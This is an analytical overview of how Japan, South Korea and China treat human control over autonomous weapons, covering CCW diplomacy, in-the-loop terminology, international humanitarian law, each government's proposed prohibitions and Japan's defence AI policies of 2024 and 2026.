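# Human control over the use of force in Japanese, South Korean and Chinese military policy

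## What human control means and where each country writes its rules

Human control over the use of force is the principle that people, not machines, should decide whom and what an armed force attacks. The governments of Japan, South Korea and China all endorse it. It became a subject of diplomacy as engineers developed more capable autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

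Such weapons were in use before the debate about them began. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980. It searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, and Sari (2026) notes that it does this without operator input. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross reported that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising. The committee is worried about a trend beyond those limits, towards use in more places and against more kinds of target, the use of swarms, and AI in the targeting process.

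Governments discuss the subject under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. The parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does most of the drafting, and its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes such a weapon in terms close to those above. In November 2026 the parties gave the group two more years to write an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

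### One attack, step by step

Arguments about control are easier to follow with an example. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post that draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, describes an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs at night, under cloud and in heavy rain.

Much of the work is over before take-off. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have vetted the compound as a target. The pilot receives a package with a description of it, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians (low, in this case), a recommended weapon, the aim points and the weather forecast. The flight then follows a cycle that NATO forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess:

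1. Find, or detection. The pilot flies to coordinates that are already in the aircraft's computer. This is mostly navigation.
2. Fix, or identification. Sensors would normally confirm that the object below is the right one. Through cloud and rain the pilot will typically not see it, and relies on the aircraft's systems and on the staff who validated the target.
3. Track. A building does not move, so there is little to do.
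4. Target, which covers selection and approval. Somebody must consider the law, the danger to civilians and the risk to friendly troops. The staff did so beforehand. Because the expected civilian harm is low, the pilot may have permission to strike without calling back for approval.
5. Engage. The computer suggests the best moment, the pilot presses the release switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates.
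6. Assess. The pilot reports a hit if one is visible. Others may have to collect more information later to learn what the bomb did.

The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point in the flight. The same steps apply in dynamic targeting, where a target turns up too late for the planning cycle, but time is short and the pilot may not know what type of target it is.

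### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms classify weapons by whether a person must approve an engagement or can stop it. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot engage until a person approves that engagement. The F-16 pilot with a thumb on the switch is in the loop, however little the pilot knows. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person approves the engagement or can stop it once the weapon is activated.

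The Phalanx can move between these categories during one fight. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how an operator normally controls the gun directly but switches it to an automatic mode when more missiles arrive than a human can track. A sailor who then watches the gun and can turn it off is on the loop. Horowitz, whose office at the Pentagon rewrote the US directive on such weapons in 2023, also imagines a missile for an air battle in which radio links have failed. A commander authorises force, a pilot launches the missile, and its seeker then uses a computer vision algorithm to look for a target. The human is out of the loop by the definition above, because nobody can overrule the missile after launch, yet Horowitz counts two human judgements, the commander's and the pilot's.

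He can do so because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. *Principles into Practice* illustrates this with the AMRAAM, a missile already in service. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and computes an intercept. The pilot is in the loop if it is drawn around the decision to launch, but nobody is if it is drawn around the guidance alone.

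Horowitz would drop the loop terms because they suggest continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided weapons lack. He also has a policy aim, since he thinks a nonexistent "human in the loop" rule is slowing American adoption of autonomous weapons. His observation about oversight holds whether or not one shares that aim. The terms are still usable for describing what a person can do about a given engagement once the weapon is active, but they are a poor measure of how much that person understands.

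### Control, judgement, involvement and supervision

Governments choose carefully among these words because each covers different human roles. Supervision means that someone watches the weapon operate and can intervene. Judgement is an informed decision about using force, which may be made hours before the weapon fires. Control, in ordinary use, is the most demanding of the four because it implies that the person can steer or stop what happens. Involvement is the broadest and can include the engineer who tests the software and the officer who writes the orders.

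These are working distinctions that no treaty fixes. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), in its *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies*, complained that control, judgement and supervision can each carry several meanings, and that what makes involvement "meaningful" varies with the weapon, its performance and the way a force operates it. Japan therefore prefers "human involvement" and applies it to a weapon's whole life. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and has consistently opposed "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners favour. According to Horowitz, it objects that many existing precision weapons would fail such a test. Negotiators in Geneva have combined judgment and control in a draft, which ThePrint quoted in March 2026 as calling for "context appropriate human judgment and control".

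The F-16 illustrates the difference between approving the use of force and controlling it. Article 36, a campaign group, holds that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control in any substantive sense. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a training and research foundation, raised a related concern with the GGE, warning of "nominal" control (GCSP, 2024). It cited research on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions, which grows as the system becomes more autonomous. In its view, a person controls a weapon only if they understand the context and have the mental and physical capacity to challenge what the system proposes. An operator with ten seconds and one screen may lack both, even though the record will show that they gave approval.

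The ICRC post replies that military organisations distribute control among analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders, who make the critical decisions at different times. It therefore treats looking for control in the pilot's cockpit as a mistake, because releasing the bomb is only one part of the targeting cycle. Roorda (2015) had similarly concluded in *NATO's Targeting Process* that weapons which perform targeting tasks without direct human input may often be lawful if people still decide when and how to use them.

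The reply is a good one for the F-16, because somebody had studied the compound, but it gets weaker as software takes over the earlier steps. If a decision support system (software that finds targets, ranks options or drafts orders) picked the compound and estimated the harm, and a tired officer accepted both, the pilot is trusting people who trusted a machine. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) described the general problem as one of distance, in which autonomy separates a human decision from its consequences in time, space and understanding.

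### What the law of armed conflict asks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies whichever term a government uses for human control. Three of its principles matter most for targeting.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to call off an attack is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall, because only the weapon could react if, for example, a bus stopped beside the target after launch.

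None of these principles mentions human control. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs acknowledges that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, but infers the need for it from two points. A system that runs without people may behave in ways its users did not intend, and the law binds the parties to a conflict, not their machines, so somebody must be answerable for each use. The GGE reached a similar conclusion in 2023. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC cites the group's finding that control is needed to uphold distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

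A weapons review takes place well before any attack. All three countries are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty leaves the method of review to each state. A review covers only the weapon, and an officer can still use a lawful weapon unlawfully. Japan insists on treating the lawfulness of a weapon and the lawfulness of its use as separate questions.

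### What counts as doctrine

Doctrine is, loosely, the authoritative guidance on how a military fights. None of the three countries has a single public document that sets out how much control people must keep over the use of force, and the texts that outsiders quote differ widely in how binding they are.

Japan's hierarchy of documents is the easiest to follow. The top level consists of three national security documents from December 2022, including the cabinet-approved National Defense Strategy. The government plans to revise them by the end of 2026. Below them is the defence ministry's own AI policy. The first was the Basic Policy, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), which the ministry describes as a compass in its one-page summary. Its successor is the Defence AI Vision of 27 November 2026, covered in The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*. It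 is intended for ministry staff and members of the Self-Defense Forces, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov*. The ministry's narrower Responsible AI Application Guideline, *責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン* (2025), covers research and development of equipment, so it also applies to the companies that take part.

These ministry texts are all executive policy, not statutes. The ministry can rewrite them when it likes, and it revised the Basic Policy after little more than two years. Not every document on the ministry's website is policy. *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* (2026), a report by Japan's Defense Science and Technology Board, urges more AI in command support and uncrewed systems, but its cover states that it does not represent the ministry's official view or policy.

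South Korea's sources need more sorting. The defence ministry publishes plans, which set goals and direct money but seldom set out what soldiers may do. A plan for "fully autonomous" systems is therefore weak evidence of what South Korean rules permit, and the lack of a ban in such a plan is even weaker evidence. The ministry also issues directives, which bind officials and troops but generally have no force outside the ministry. Acquisition rules, which the ministry shares with the arms procurement agency, the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), set the requirements a weapon must meet before the forces can have it. A statute would rank above all of these, and in December 2025 a national committee on AI strategy called for a Defense AI Framework Act. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi 2026) reports that responsibility for military AI had until then been divided among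 the ministry, DAPA, the armed services and research institutes. In January 2026 the ministry created a bureau for AI planning to bring it together.

China publishes less of its binding military rules than Japan or South Korea does. Chinese diplomats submit position papers on military AI to UN bodies, and these are official but written for other governments. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issues white papers that explain defence policy in broad terms. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body at the head of the armed forces, issues the regulations on how commanders of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) must fight, but these are classified. Outsiders therefore infer doctrine from what the PLA allows its people to publish, mainly textbooks from its academies and articles in its newspaper.

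Those inferences need care. A textbook for senior officers is probably close to official thinking, since the PLA uses it to teach. An article by one officer may be a proposal, part of an internal debate or an attempt to keep up with foreign journals. Some Chinese defence writers have described a progression from "human in the loop" to "data in the loop" as automation advances. This shows what officers may discuss in print, but not that any PLA unit has orders to remove people from a decision to fire. The same caution applies to reassuring articles about keeping humans in command.

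The three forces write these rules under pressure to hand more work to machines. Japan's Self-Defense Forces have struggled since the 2010s to recruit and keep personnel because of demography and low interest among the young, according to Hinata-Yamaguchi's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning* (2026), while China, North Korea and Russia have become more active around the country. After studying the war between the US-Israeli side and Iran, Japan's defence ministry also concluded that the country must not fall behind the pace of American decision-making, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). South Korea too has fewer young people to conscript, and already uses AI instead of sentries to watch parts of its northern border. It also faces North Korean nuclear missiles, and Choi notes that its planners want AI to shorten the time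 needed to decide on a strike against them. China's leaders aim to fully modernise the PLA by 2035 and make it a "world-class" military by mid-century. They measure it against the United States and see AI as a way to catch up.

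## Which autonomous weapons each government says must not exist

Japan, South Korea and China all want machines to relieve their soldiers, but each has told the UN that some autonomous weapons should be prohibited. All three start from the two-tier approach, which the GGE endorsed by consensus in 2023. Under this approach, states prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the others so that their users stay within the law. The three governments differ over which weapons belong in the prohibited tier.

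A government can prohibit autonomous weapons because of their effects, which rules out any weapon too crude to distinguish soldiers from civilians. It can also prohibit them for lacking human control, which rules out even accurate weapons. Japan would prohibit a weapon on either ground, while South Korea considers only effects. China would prohibit a weapon only if both grounds and three further conditions apply.

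### Japan: unlawful weapons and weapons without people

In its working paper of 24 May 2024 for the UN Secretary-General and the GGE, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs would decide which weapons to forbid by asking which functions make a weapon impossible to use lawfully. It thinks governments can work on that question without first agreeing on a definition of LAWS. The ministry doubts that degree of autonomy alone can separate permitted from forbidden weapons, because autonomy is a spectrum and the technology keeps changing.

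It then describes two groups of weapons that states must not develop or use. It joins the groups with "or", so a weapon in either one is prohibited.

One group is unlawful weapons: those that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, those that are inherently indiscriminate, and any others that nobody can use in accordance with IHL. The ministry's examples are weapons designed to kill or injure people indiscriminately or to target civilians. These criteria do not depend on autonomy, so an unguided rocket too inaccurate to aim at any military target would also meet them.

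The other group is autonomous weapons with lethal force that "operate completely without human involvement". The ministry applies this phrase to weapons that "do not involve an appropriate level of human judgment" and "cannot be operated within a responsible chain of human command and control". It does not define "appropriate" with a figure or a procedure, but it explains elsewhere in the paper that judgement depends on commanders and operators having enough information about the weapon, and on the weapon's effects being predictable and reliable.

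One reason the ministry gives for this clause is that lethal weapons without any human involvement have, at present, "not necessarily reached a stage of ensuring compliance with IHL". Better engineering might one day meet that objection, but it would not meet the ministry's other one, that nobody may be answerable for what such a weapon does. Japan has repeatedly said that it does not intend to develop such weapons, and the defence ministry applies this stated intention when it screens its own projects.

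For all other autonomous weapons, Japan prefers limits that people set in advance. The ministry considers it particularly important to limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. It mentions self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation mechanisms as ways to enforce these limits. An officer can set all these limits before launch, so they suit a weapon that nobody can contact or monitor afterwards.

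### South Korea: the law of armed conflict alone

South Korea submitted its views on the same day as Japan, and they appear in the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on lethal autonomous weapons. South Korea's working understanding of LAWS is close to Japan's description. The government would prohibit LAWS that by their nature cannot be used in accordance with IHL, on the grounds of superfluous injury, unnecessary suffering and inherent indiscriminateness. It says that how to regulate the rest needs further discussion.

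South Korea's description of unlawful weapons matches Japan's but omits the clause on human involvement, evidently on purpose. South Korea states that a degree of human involvement is "not necessarily a requirement" for complying with international humanitarian law. In its view, whether a weapon needs human involvement depends on the case, and the deciding factors are the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Its submission later lists measures that reduce risk, including training, safeguards such as data protection, and a responsible chain of human command and control throughout the weapon's life. South Korea therefore treats the chain of command as a way to reduce risk in weapons it would allow, whereas Japan includes the absence of such a chain in its description of a forbidden weapon.

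South Korea refers to draft articles for its basic position, which it wrote in March 2023 with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Poland joined that May. In the version that the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2023) circulated, Article 1 begins by restating that IHL, which already binds the sponsors, prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot be used in accordance with it. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the later articles contain measures to help forces observe distinction, proportionality and precaution, and to keep people accountable. The sponsors have since resubmitted the draft, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows Japan and South Korea still among them, with Czechia and the three Baltic states as newer members.

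The sponsors of the shared draft disagree about human control. Canada told the United Nations that weapons able to operate without a degree of human control and accountability would not comply with IHL. Australia opposes a standard of human control because IHL contains no express requirement for one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Japan agrees with Canada on this point, while South Korea's position is much closer to Australia's. They can all support an article that forbids whatever IHL forbids, because each government can decide for itself what IHL requires of people.

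South Korea has not since elaborated on which autonomous weapons must not exist. Its *Working paper* (2025) supports the GGE as the place to negotiate and warns against "hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion", but adds no test for a forbidden weapon.

### China: five traits at once

China's position has shifted more than Japan's or South Korea's. According to an analysis in Lawfare, China supported a binding protocol on LAWS in December 2016, modelled on the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, but dropped that support in its position paper of April 2018. Days after submitting the paper, its delegation announced that it wanted a protocol after all, to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) adds that the delegation stressed the ban would cover use only, and that the Chinese air force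 published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day, both of which made observers wary.

The 2018 paper also introduced the five traits that China still uses. At that time they were its definition of LAWS as a whole, as *China's position on autonomous weapons* recounts. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) they became the definition of a narrower class, "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

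- Lethality. The weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- Autonomy. No person intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination. Once the weapon has started, there is no way to end its operation.
- Indiscriminate killing. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution. It learns from its environment and expands its own functions and capabilities beyond what people expect.

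A weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under China's proposed ban. China introduces them as characteristics that "should include but not limited to" the list, which might suggest an open set of warning signs, but its next paragraph proposes a legal ban for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". China confirmed this requirement when the GGE discussed the paper on 25 July 2022. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) reports that Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, and China replied that the five features cannot be singled out and must be taken together. The phrase "not limited to" does not widen the ban, because a sixth required characteristic would leave fewer weapons inside it.

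China again cited the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as the model for a treaty. The protocol bans the use and transfer of these lasers but not their development. A similar treaty would let a state build and test an unacceptable autonomous weapon, though China separately calls for "self-restraint" in research and development. Japan's criterion, by contrast, covers development as well as use.

The paper's criteria for "acceptable" weapons are more demanding. These weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but must always be under human control. They must be secure, credible, reliable and manageable, comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution, and allow people to suspend them at any time. China wants regulation to vary by weapon type and leaves the specific measures to each country. It also asks the GGE to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed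 at equipment from those aimed at people, but does not propose different rules for them.

China told the United Nations in 2024 that it had proposed five characteristics and was willing to keep discussing them. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the November 2025 meeting of the CCW parties, states general policy and neither repeats nor changes the five characteristics.

### Two munitions and a gun

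People control these three hypothetical weapons in different ways. The first is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. It picks its own target while an operator watches and can recall it. The second is the same munition after it has lost its radio link, but its commander confined it before launch to one stretch of coast and one class of target, air-defence radars. The third is a gun on a fixed mount whose computer finds and aims at a target but cannot fire until a person approves the shot.

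| Weapon | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition with recall | Allowed, because a person is involved | Allowed if anyone can use it lawfully | Acceptable if people can suspend it at any time and it complies with IHL |
| Munition without a link | Probably allowed, within limits; "appropriate" judgement is the open point | Allowed if anyone can use it lawfully | Outside the ban, but not acceptable either |
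| Gun with approval for each shot | Not an autonomous weapon; IHL still applies | Not an autonomous weapon; IHL still applies | Outside the ban, because a person intervenes |

The gun is the simplest case. A person's approval is a further intervention by an operator, so the gun falls outside the Japanese and South Korean descriptions of an autonomous weapon. It also lacks the autonomy a weapon must have to fall under China's ban. The governments do not specify how good the approval has to be, although Japan comes closest by demanding that operators have sufficient information. A soldier who accepts every cue within two seconds would still count as approving. The Netherlands is stricter, and according to Stop Killer Robots it would classify a weapon as autonomous if human control over it is only "nominal". Under that approach, the way the crew works could make the gun an autonomous weapon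 without any change to the machine.

All three governments' tests would allow the recallable munition, but for different reasons. It passes Japan's test because an operator is present, so it does not operate "completely without human involvement". It passes China's because someone can stop it, so it lacks one of the five traits. Under South Korea's test, the munition must be capable of lawful use, and it presumably is, since it can hit a radar in an empty area. For South Korea, the ability to recall it matters only afterwards, when the operator has to call off an attack that would harm too many civilians.

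Many weapons cannot break off an attack in the last seconds of a dive. Read literally, China's phrase "at any time" would exclude them from the acceptable class, even if their operators could have recalled them a minute earlier. China does not say whether it means the phrase that strictly.

The governments' answers differ when a munition has no communications link to its operators. This case also matters most in practice, because an enemy can jam the link in mid-flight and leave operators unable to recall the munition.

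Japan would probably allow this munition. The ministry counts human involvement before launch, and here a commander within a chain of command chose the area and the kind of target and ordered the launch. The limits on target and area are two of the four that Japan recommends. Presumably the ministry would also want a limit on the number of attacks and one on duration, such as a timer that destroys the munition after half an hour. It is unclear when judgement before launch stops being "appropriate". A commander who sends the munition over a whole district for a week knows much less about what it will find than one who sends it over open coast for twenty minutes, yet both have been "involved" in the same way.

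As before, South Korea's answer depends on whether anyone could use the munition lawfully, and someone probably could, for instance against radars far from any civilians. Launching it over a town might be unlawful, because nobody could call off the attack, but the weapon itself would still not be in the prohibited tier. South Korea does not say how large an area or how long a flight a person may approve in advance, only that the need for people is "case specific".

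This munition fits neither of the two classes, unacceptable and acceptable, into which China proposes to sort autonomous weapons. A weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five of the traits China lists, and this one has three: it is lethal, nobody intervenes after launch, and nobody can end its mission. It lacks the other two because it attacks only radars, rather than killing regardless of targets, and does not learn. It is not acceptable either, because that class requires that people be able to suspend the weapon at any time. China does not define termination or control closely enough to settle whether a self-destruct timer counts as a way of terminating the operation, or whether the commander's limits amount to continuing control. China encourages more specific criteria only for autonomy and evolution.

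### How much China's ban would cover

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, calls China's five-trait definition of banned weapons "remarkably narrow". He argues that because a weapon must have all five traits to be banned, China excludes a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which it is developing. Some of these might still be unable to distinguish civilians reliably or judge proportionality in a crowded place. He thinks the rest of China's scheme fits on-the-loop supervision better than human approval of each attack, and he adds that it is harder to hold anyone responsible when a weapon has substantial but not full autonomy.

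If the munition without a link also had no limits and attacked anything that moved, anywhere it could reach, Japan and South Korea would then forbid it as inherently indiscriminate. It would have four of China's five traits, but China's ban would still not cover it because its software does not learn.

China could answer that example by pointing to its statement to the United Nations that IHL applies fully to all weapons, which makes an indiscriminate munition unlawful whether or not it meets the five-trait test. But every weapon that does meet the test kills indiscriminately by definition, and IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. A treaty on China's terms might add clarity or controls on transfers, but it would not make any lawful weapon unlawful. Militaries also seem unlikely to want a weapon that attacks regardless of target, cannot be switched off and develops in ways its makers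 did not expect, because it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy.

China's main argument for drawing the line where it does is that autonomy at certain links of what it calls the killing chain (observation, orientation, decision and action) does not necessarily have indiscriminate effects. A drone that only gathers intelligence, it says, raises no humanitarian concern however autonomous it is. China therefore argues that general prohibitions or restrictions might undermine countries' legitimate defence, and even their right to use the technology peacefully. It also argues that widening the discussion produces more disagreement and makes any diplomatic result less likely.

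The argument about the killing chain is a good reason not to ban a weapon merely because software navigates it or finds its targets. It does not explain why states should ban a weapon that nobody controls and nobody can stop only if it is also indiscriminate and self-evolving. A ban on lethal weapons that required only the first three of China's traits would not cover intelligence drones. It would cover the munition without a link, which a government that expects heavy jamming may well want to keep. This is consistent with Mako's suspicion that China is protecting its own programmes, though the wording of a diplomatic paper is not proof of what a government is building.

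The diplomatic argument deserves more weight than Mako gives it. A body that decides by consensus can agree on a narrow ban when it cannot agree on a broad one, and the protocol on blinding lasers was a narrow ban. But such a ban achieves little if no armed force wants the weapon.

China's exchange with Canada over lethality is a further reason to side with the critics. Canada worried that a focus on lethal weapons could allow non-lethal ones. China replied that this was not a problem, because lethality is only one of five traits that go together. Acheson reports the reply without testing it, but it fails. If a weapon must have all five traits to be banned, a non-lethal weapon is exempt however little control anyone has over it. A drone designed to blind or maim people, but not to kill them, would not be banned.

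Other governments have proposed bans with fewer conditions. In April 2018 a group of African states set only one, recommending a ban on LAWS "that are not under human control", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). Pakistan's proposal to the United Nations contains several grounds for prohibition that resemble Japan's and China's, but any one of them would be enough. One covers weapons that decide on force without human control and whose user cannot understand, predict and explain those decisions. Another covers weapons whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires. According to the summary by Stop Killer Robots, the Netherlands has suggested that states might prohibit a weapon simply because it can change its assigned task or goal without human approval. That is close to China's evolution trait, but China would also require four other traits.

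### Japan's joined conditions

Japan's clause on human involvement also combines several conditions. If a weapon must meet all of them to be forbidden, it has to be lethal, operate completely without human involvement, lack an appropriate level of human judgement and be impossible to operate within a responsible chain of command. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an armed force can operate almost any weapon within a chain of command if an officer with authority orders the launch. On this reading, the clause would cover little beyond a machine that starts attacks on its own or that its owners no longer control.

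The remarks about judgement and command could also be read more mildly, as describing what "completely without human involvement" means rather than adding requirements. The ministry's English wording allows both readings, because it sets the remarks off with a comma, as is usual for a description, but introduces the whole list as "conditions" that a weapon fulfils.

Even on the milder reading, Japan's position rules out few weapons, because the word "completely" still applies. Japan applies "involvement" to a weapon's whole life, from design onwards. Even when a munition has no communications link, people have tested it, loaded its target list and launched it. A weapon with no human involvement at any stage is about as hard to find as one with all five of the traits China lists.

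Japan's test is nevertheless broader than China's in three ways. A weapon fails Japan's test if it is indiscriminate, even if it has no other fault. The prohibition also covers development. Finally, the clause on human involvement could in principle forbid an accurate weapon, because it does not require harm to civilians, whereas China would never ban a weapon that can distinguish between targets. The criticism that Japan's test forbids almost nothing is therefore wrong about the test as a whole, but it has more force against the clause on human involvement. That clause is very narrow, and it is the only part of the test that can add to existing law, because IHL already prohibits the unlawful weapons the test covers.

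Seven European governments, including France and Germany, used similar wording in 2022 when they proposed to outlaw lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", as Acheson recorded. Like Japan's wording, theirs includes "completely" and mentions command, but it refers to control where Japan refers to involvement. This difference could change the result for the munition without a link, because its commander was involved in the attack but arguably nobody controls the munition after launch.

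Canada's submission to the United Nations offers an alternative that keeps Japan's preferred term. It describes fully autonomous weapons as those that lack "appropriate human involvement", so a weapon could meet the description even if a human had some involvement. A commander who let the munition operate across a whole district for a week could fail this test, whereas signing the launch order might be enough under Japan's wording.

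## Japan's rule that people command and bear responsibility

Japan's pledges at the UN concern weapons it will not build, but the defence ministry has also twice set out a rule on people's role in using the AI that the Self-Defense Forces do have. In the Basic Policy of July 2024, it told users to ensure "human involvement". In the Defence AI Vision of 27 November 2026, it declared that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", which a Kyodo report in The Straits Times treats as stronger language on human oversight. "Ultimate command" on its own does not require a commander to approve any engagement. The ministry does ask more of people in the Vision than in the Basic Policy, but mostly in the sentences about supervising and interrupting a system.

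### The Basic Policy of 2024

Japan's Ministry of Defense wrote the Basic Policy to increase the use of AI, and much of the document concerns data, staff and software. It begins with what machine learning can and cannot do. AI finds patterns in data and applies them to a problem that someone sets. It performs poorly in situations that have no precedent and cannot identify the problem itself, so people must first identify a problem and then ask whether AI would help. According to the ministry, a suitable task also has a correct answer (or what looks like one), falls within AI's abilities and comes with enough good data.

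Targeting meets those conditions only in part. A radar track either is or is not a missile, and the forces collect surveillance data every day. But software has no set of correct answers from which to learn whether destroying a bridge is worth the likely harm to the village beside it.

The policy covers seven fields: detecting and identifying targets, collecting and analysing information, command and control, logistics, uncrewed assets, cybersecurity, and office work. The ministry also encourages staff to try AI in other fields. Target detection, command and control, and uncrewed assets come closest to the use of force. In command and control, the ministry wants AI to derive courses of action from surveillance and intelligence, improve targeting, and present options to a commander in good time. In uncrewed assets, it wants AI to handle both vehicle control and "action decisions" (行動判断), so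 that the vehicles can operate more autonomously and work with crewed equipment.

Just before this list, the ministry writes that AI's role is to support human judgement and that users should bear in mind the need to ensure human involvement. It repeats the point in its one-page summary. This fits awkwardly with the plan for uncrewed assets, because a machine that decides its own actions does more than support human judgement, unless one counts the judgement of the person who sent it out.

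The rule is soft partly because the defence ministry based "human involvement" in the Basic Policy on two civilian documents, written for people who were mostly not thinking about weapons. One is a set of government principles from 2019, which describe AI as an advanced tool that assists people. The other is a guideline for businesses that the communications and economy ministries issued in April 2024. It asks companies to consider bringing in human judgement instead of letting AI decide alone. The guideline is not binding, and the defence ministry warns that not all of it suits defence.

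The firmest statement on human control is in a footnote about training. As an example of what every user should know, the ministry says that AI can produce statements with no basis in fact and that a person must make the final judgement. Read literally, this would require a person to judge every AI output. The ministry is unlikely to have meant that, because the passage is about basic AI literacy and the warning about invented facts applies more naturally to chatbots than to missile seekers.

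The policy makes two commitments on weapons, the first stronger than the second. The ministry will not develop or introduce equipment if international or domestic law forbids its use. The policy also restates Japan's declaration that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. This second commitment is only a statement of intent, and it covers only development. Read literally, it would not stop the ministry from buying such a weapon abroad, although the first commitment would if the weapon were unlawful.

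### The five principles of the Vision

Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi announced the replacement on 15 November 2026. Jiji Press quoted him as saying that the ministry would not hesitate to revise its policy in a field that changes so quickly. The fullest account of the result is 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site that quotes the document at length. In translation, the five principles are:

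1. People hold judgement and responsibility.
2. Responsible use based on law and rules.
3. Safety, reliability, transparency and accountability.
4. Secure the ability to use necessary technology and data continuously and autonomously.
5. Start from the mission, and introduce and improve quickly.

Much of the new wording reflects changes in the technology since 2024. The ministry now expects to use AI in robots, as well as AI agents, which are programs that connect to several systems and carry out a series of tasks within a set authority. A person can check a translation or a labelled satellite image before using it, but an agent may take dozens of steps before it produces anything a person would think to check. The ministry therefore wants people to do more than confirm AI output. They are to set the system's purpose and authority, supervise it according to its use and risk, and intervene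 when necessary.

Principle 1 makes this a rule. AI supports human judgement, while people make the decisions and keep ultimate command and responsibility. They define the AI's purpose and the limits of its authority, monitor what it does, and have a mechanism for intervening if necessary. To address automation bias, the ministry also requires training for users and supervisors, who must not accept the AI's proposals uncritically and must remain able to check them against other information and their own expertise.

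Principle 3 supports this with continuing checks, because AI's performance can change after a unit receives it. The ministry wants tests before introduction, monitoring in service, periodic re-evaluation and a way to return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. It also wants people to be able to trace the data and processing that influenced a judgement, as far as technically possible and reasonable. After a mistaken attack, such a record could help an investigator determine whether an officer had good reason to trust the AI.

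Under principle 4, the ministry wants to decide for itself when to update, improve, stop or replace a system, including one it bought from an outside supplier. This reads like procurement policy, but it too affects command, because a commander has little authority over software that only the supplier can switch off.

The ministry has hardly changed its wording on autonomous weapons. Principle 2 again notes that Japan has declared that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons beyond human involvement. English readers could easily miss this continuity because UA.News' *Japan publishes AI use rules for Self-Defense Forces*, which relays a Japan Times report, describes the weapons as operating "outside human control". The Japanese word is 関与 (involvement), the broader term that Japan's diplomats prefer. The new policy therefore does not show that Japan has adopted control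 as its test for a forbidden weapon.

### Whether the new wording is stricter

The Japanese word translated as "ultimate", 最終的な, can also mean "final". A final decision might be the last one before a weapon fires, and a person who had to make it would be in the loop. Ultimate command more naturally means the highest authority over a force. Commanders routinely hold that authority without approving each subordinate's targets, and an admiral remains in command of a ship while its guns fire automatically.

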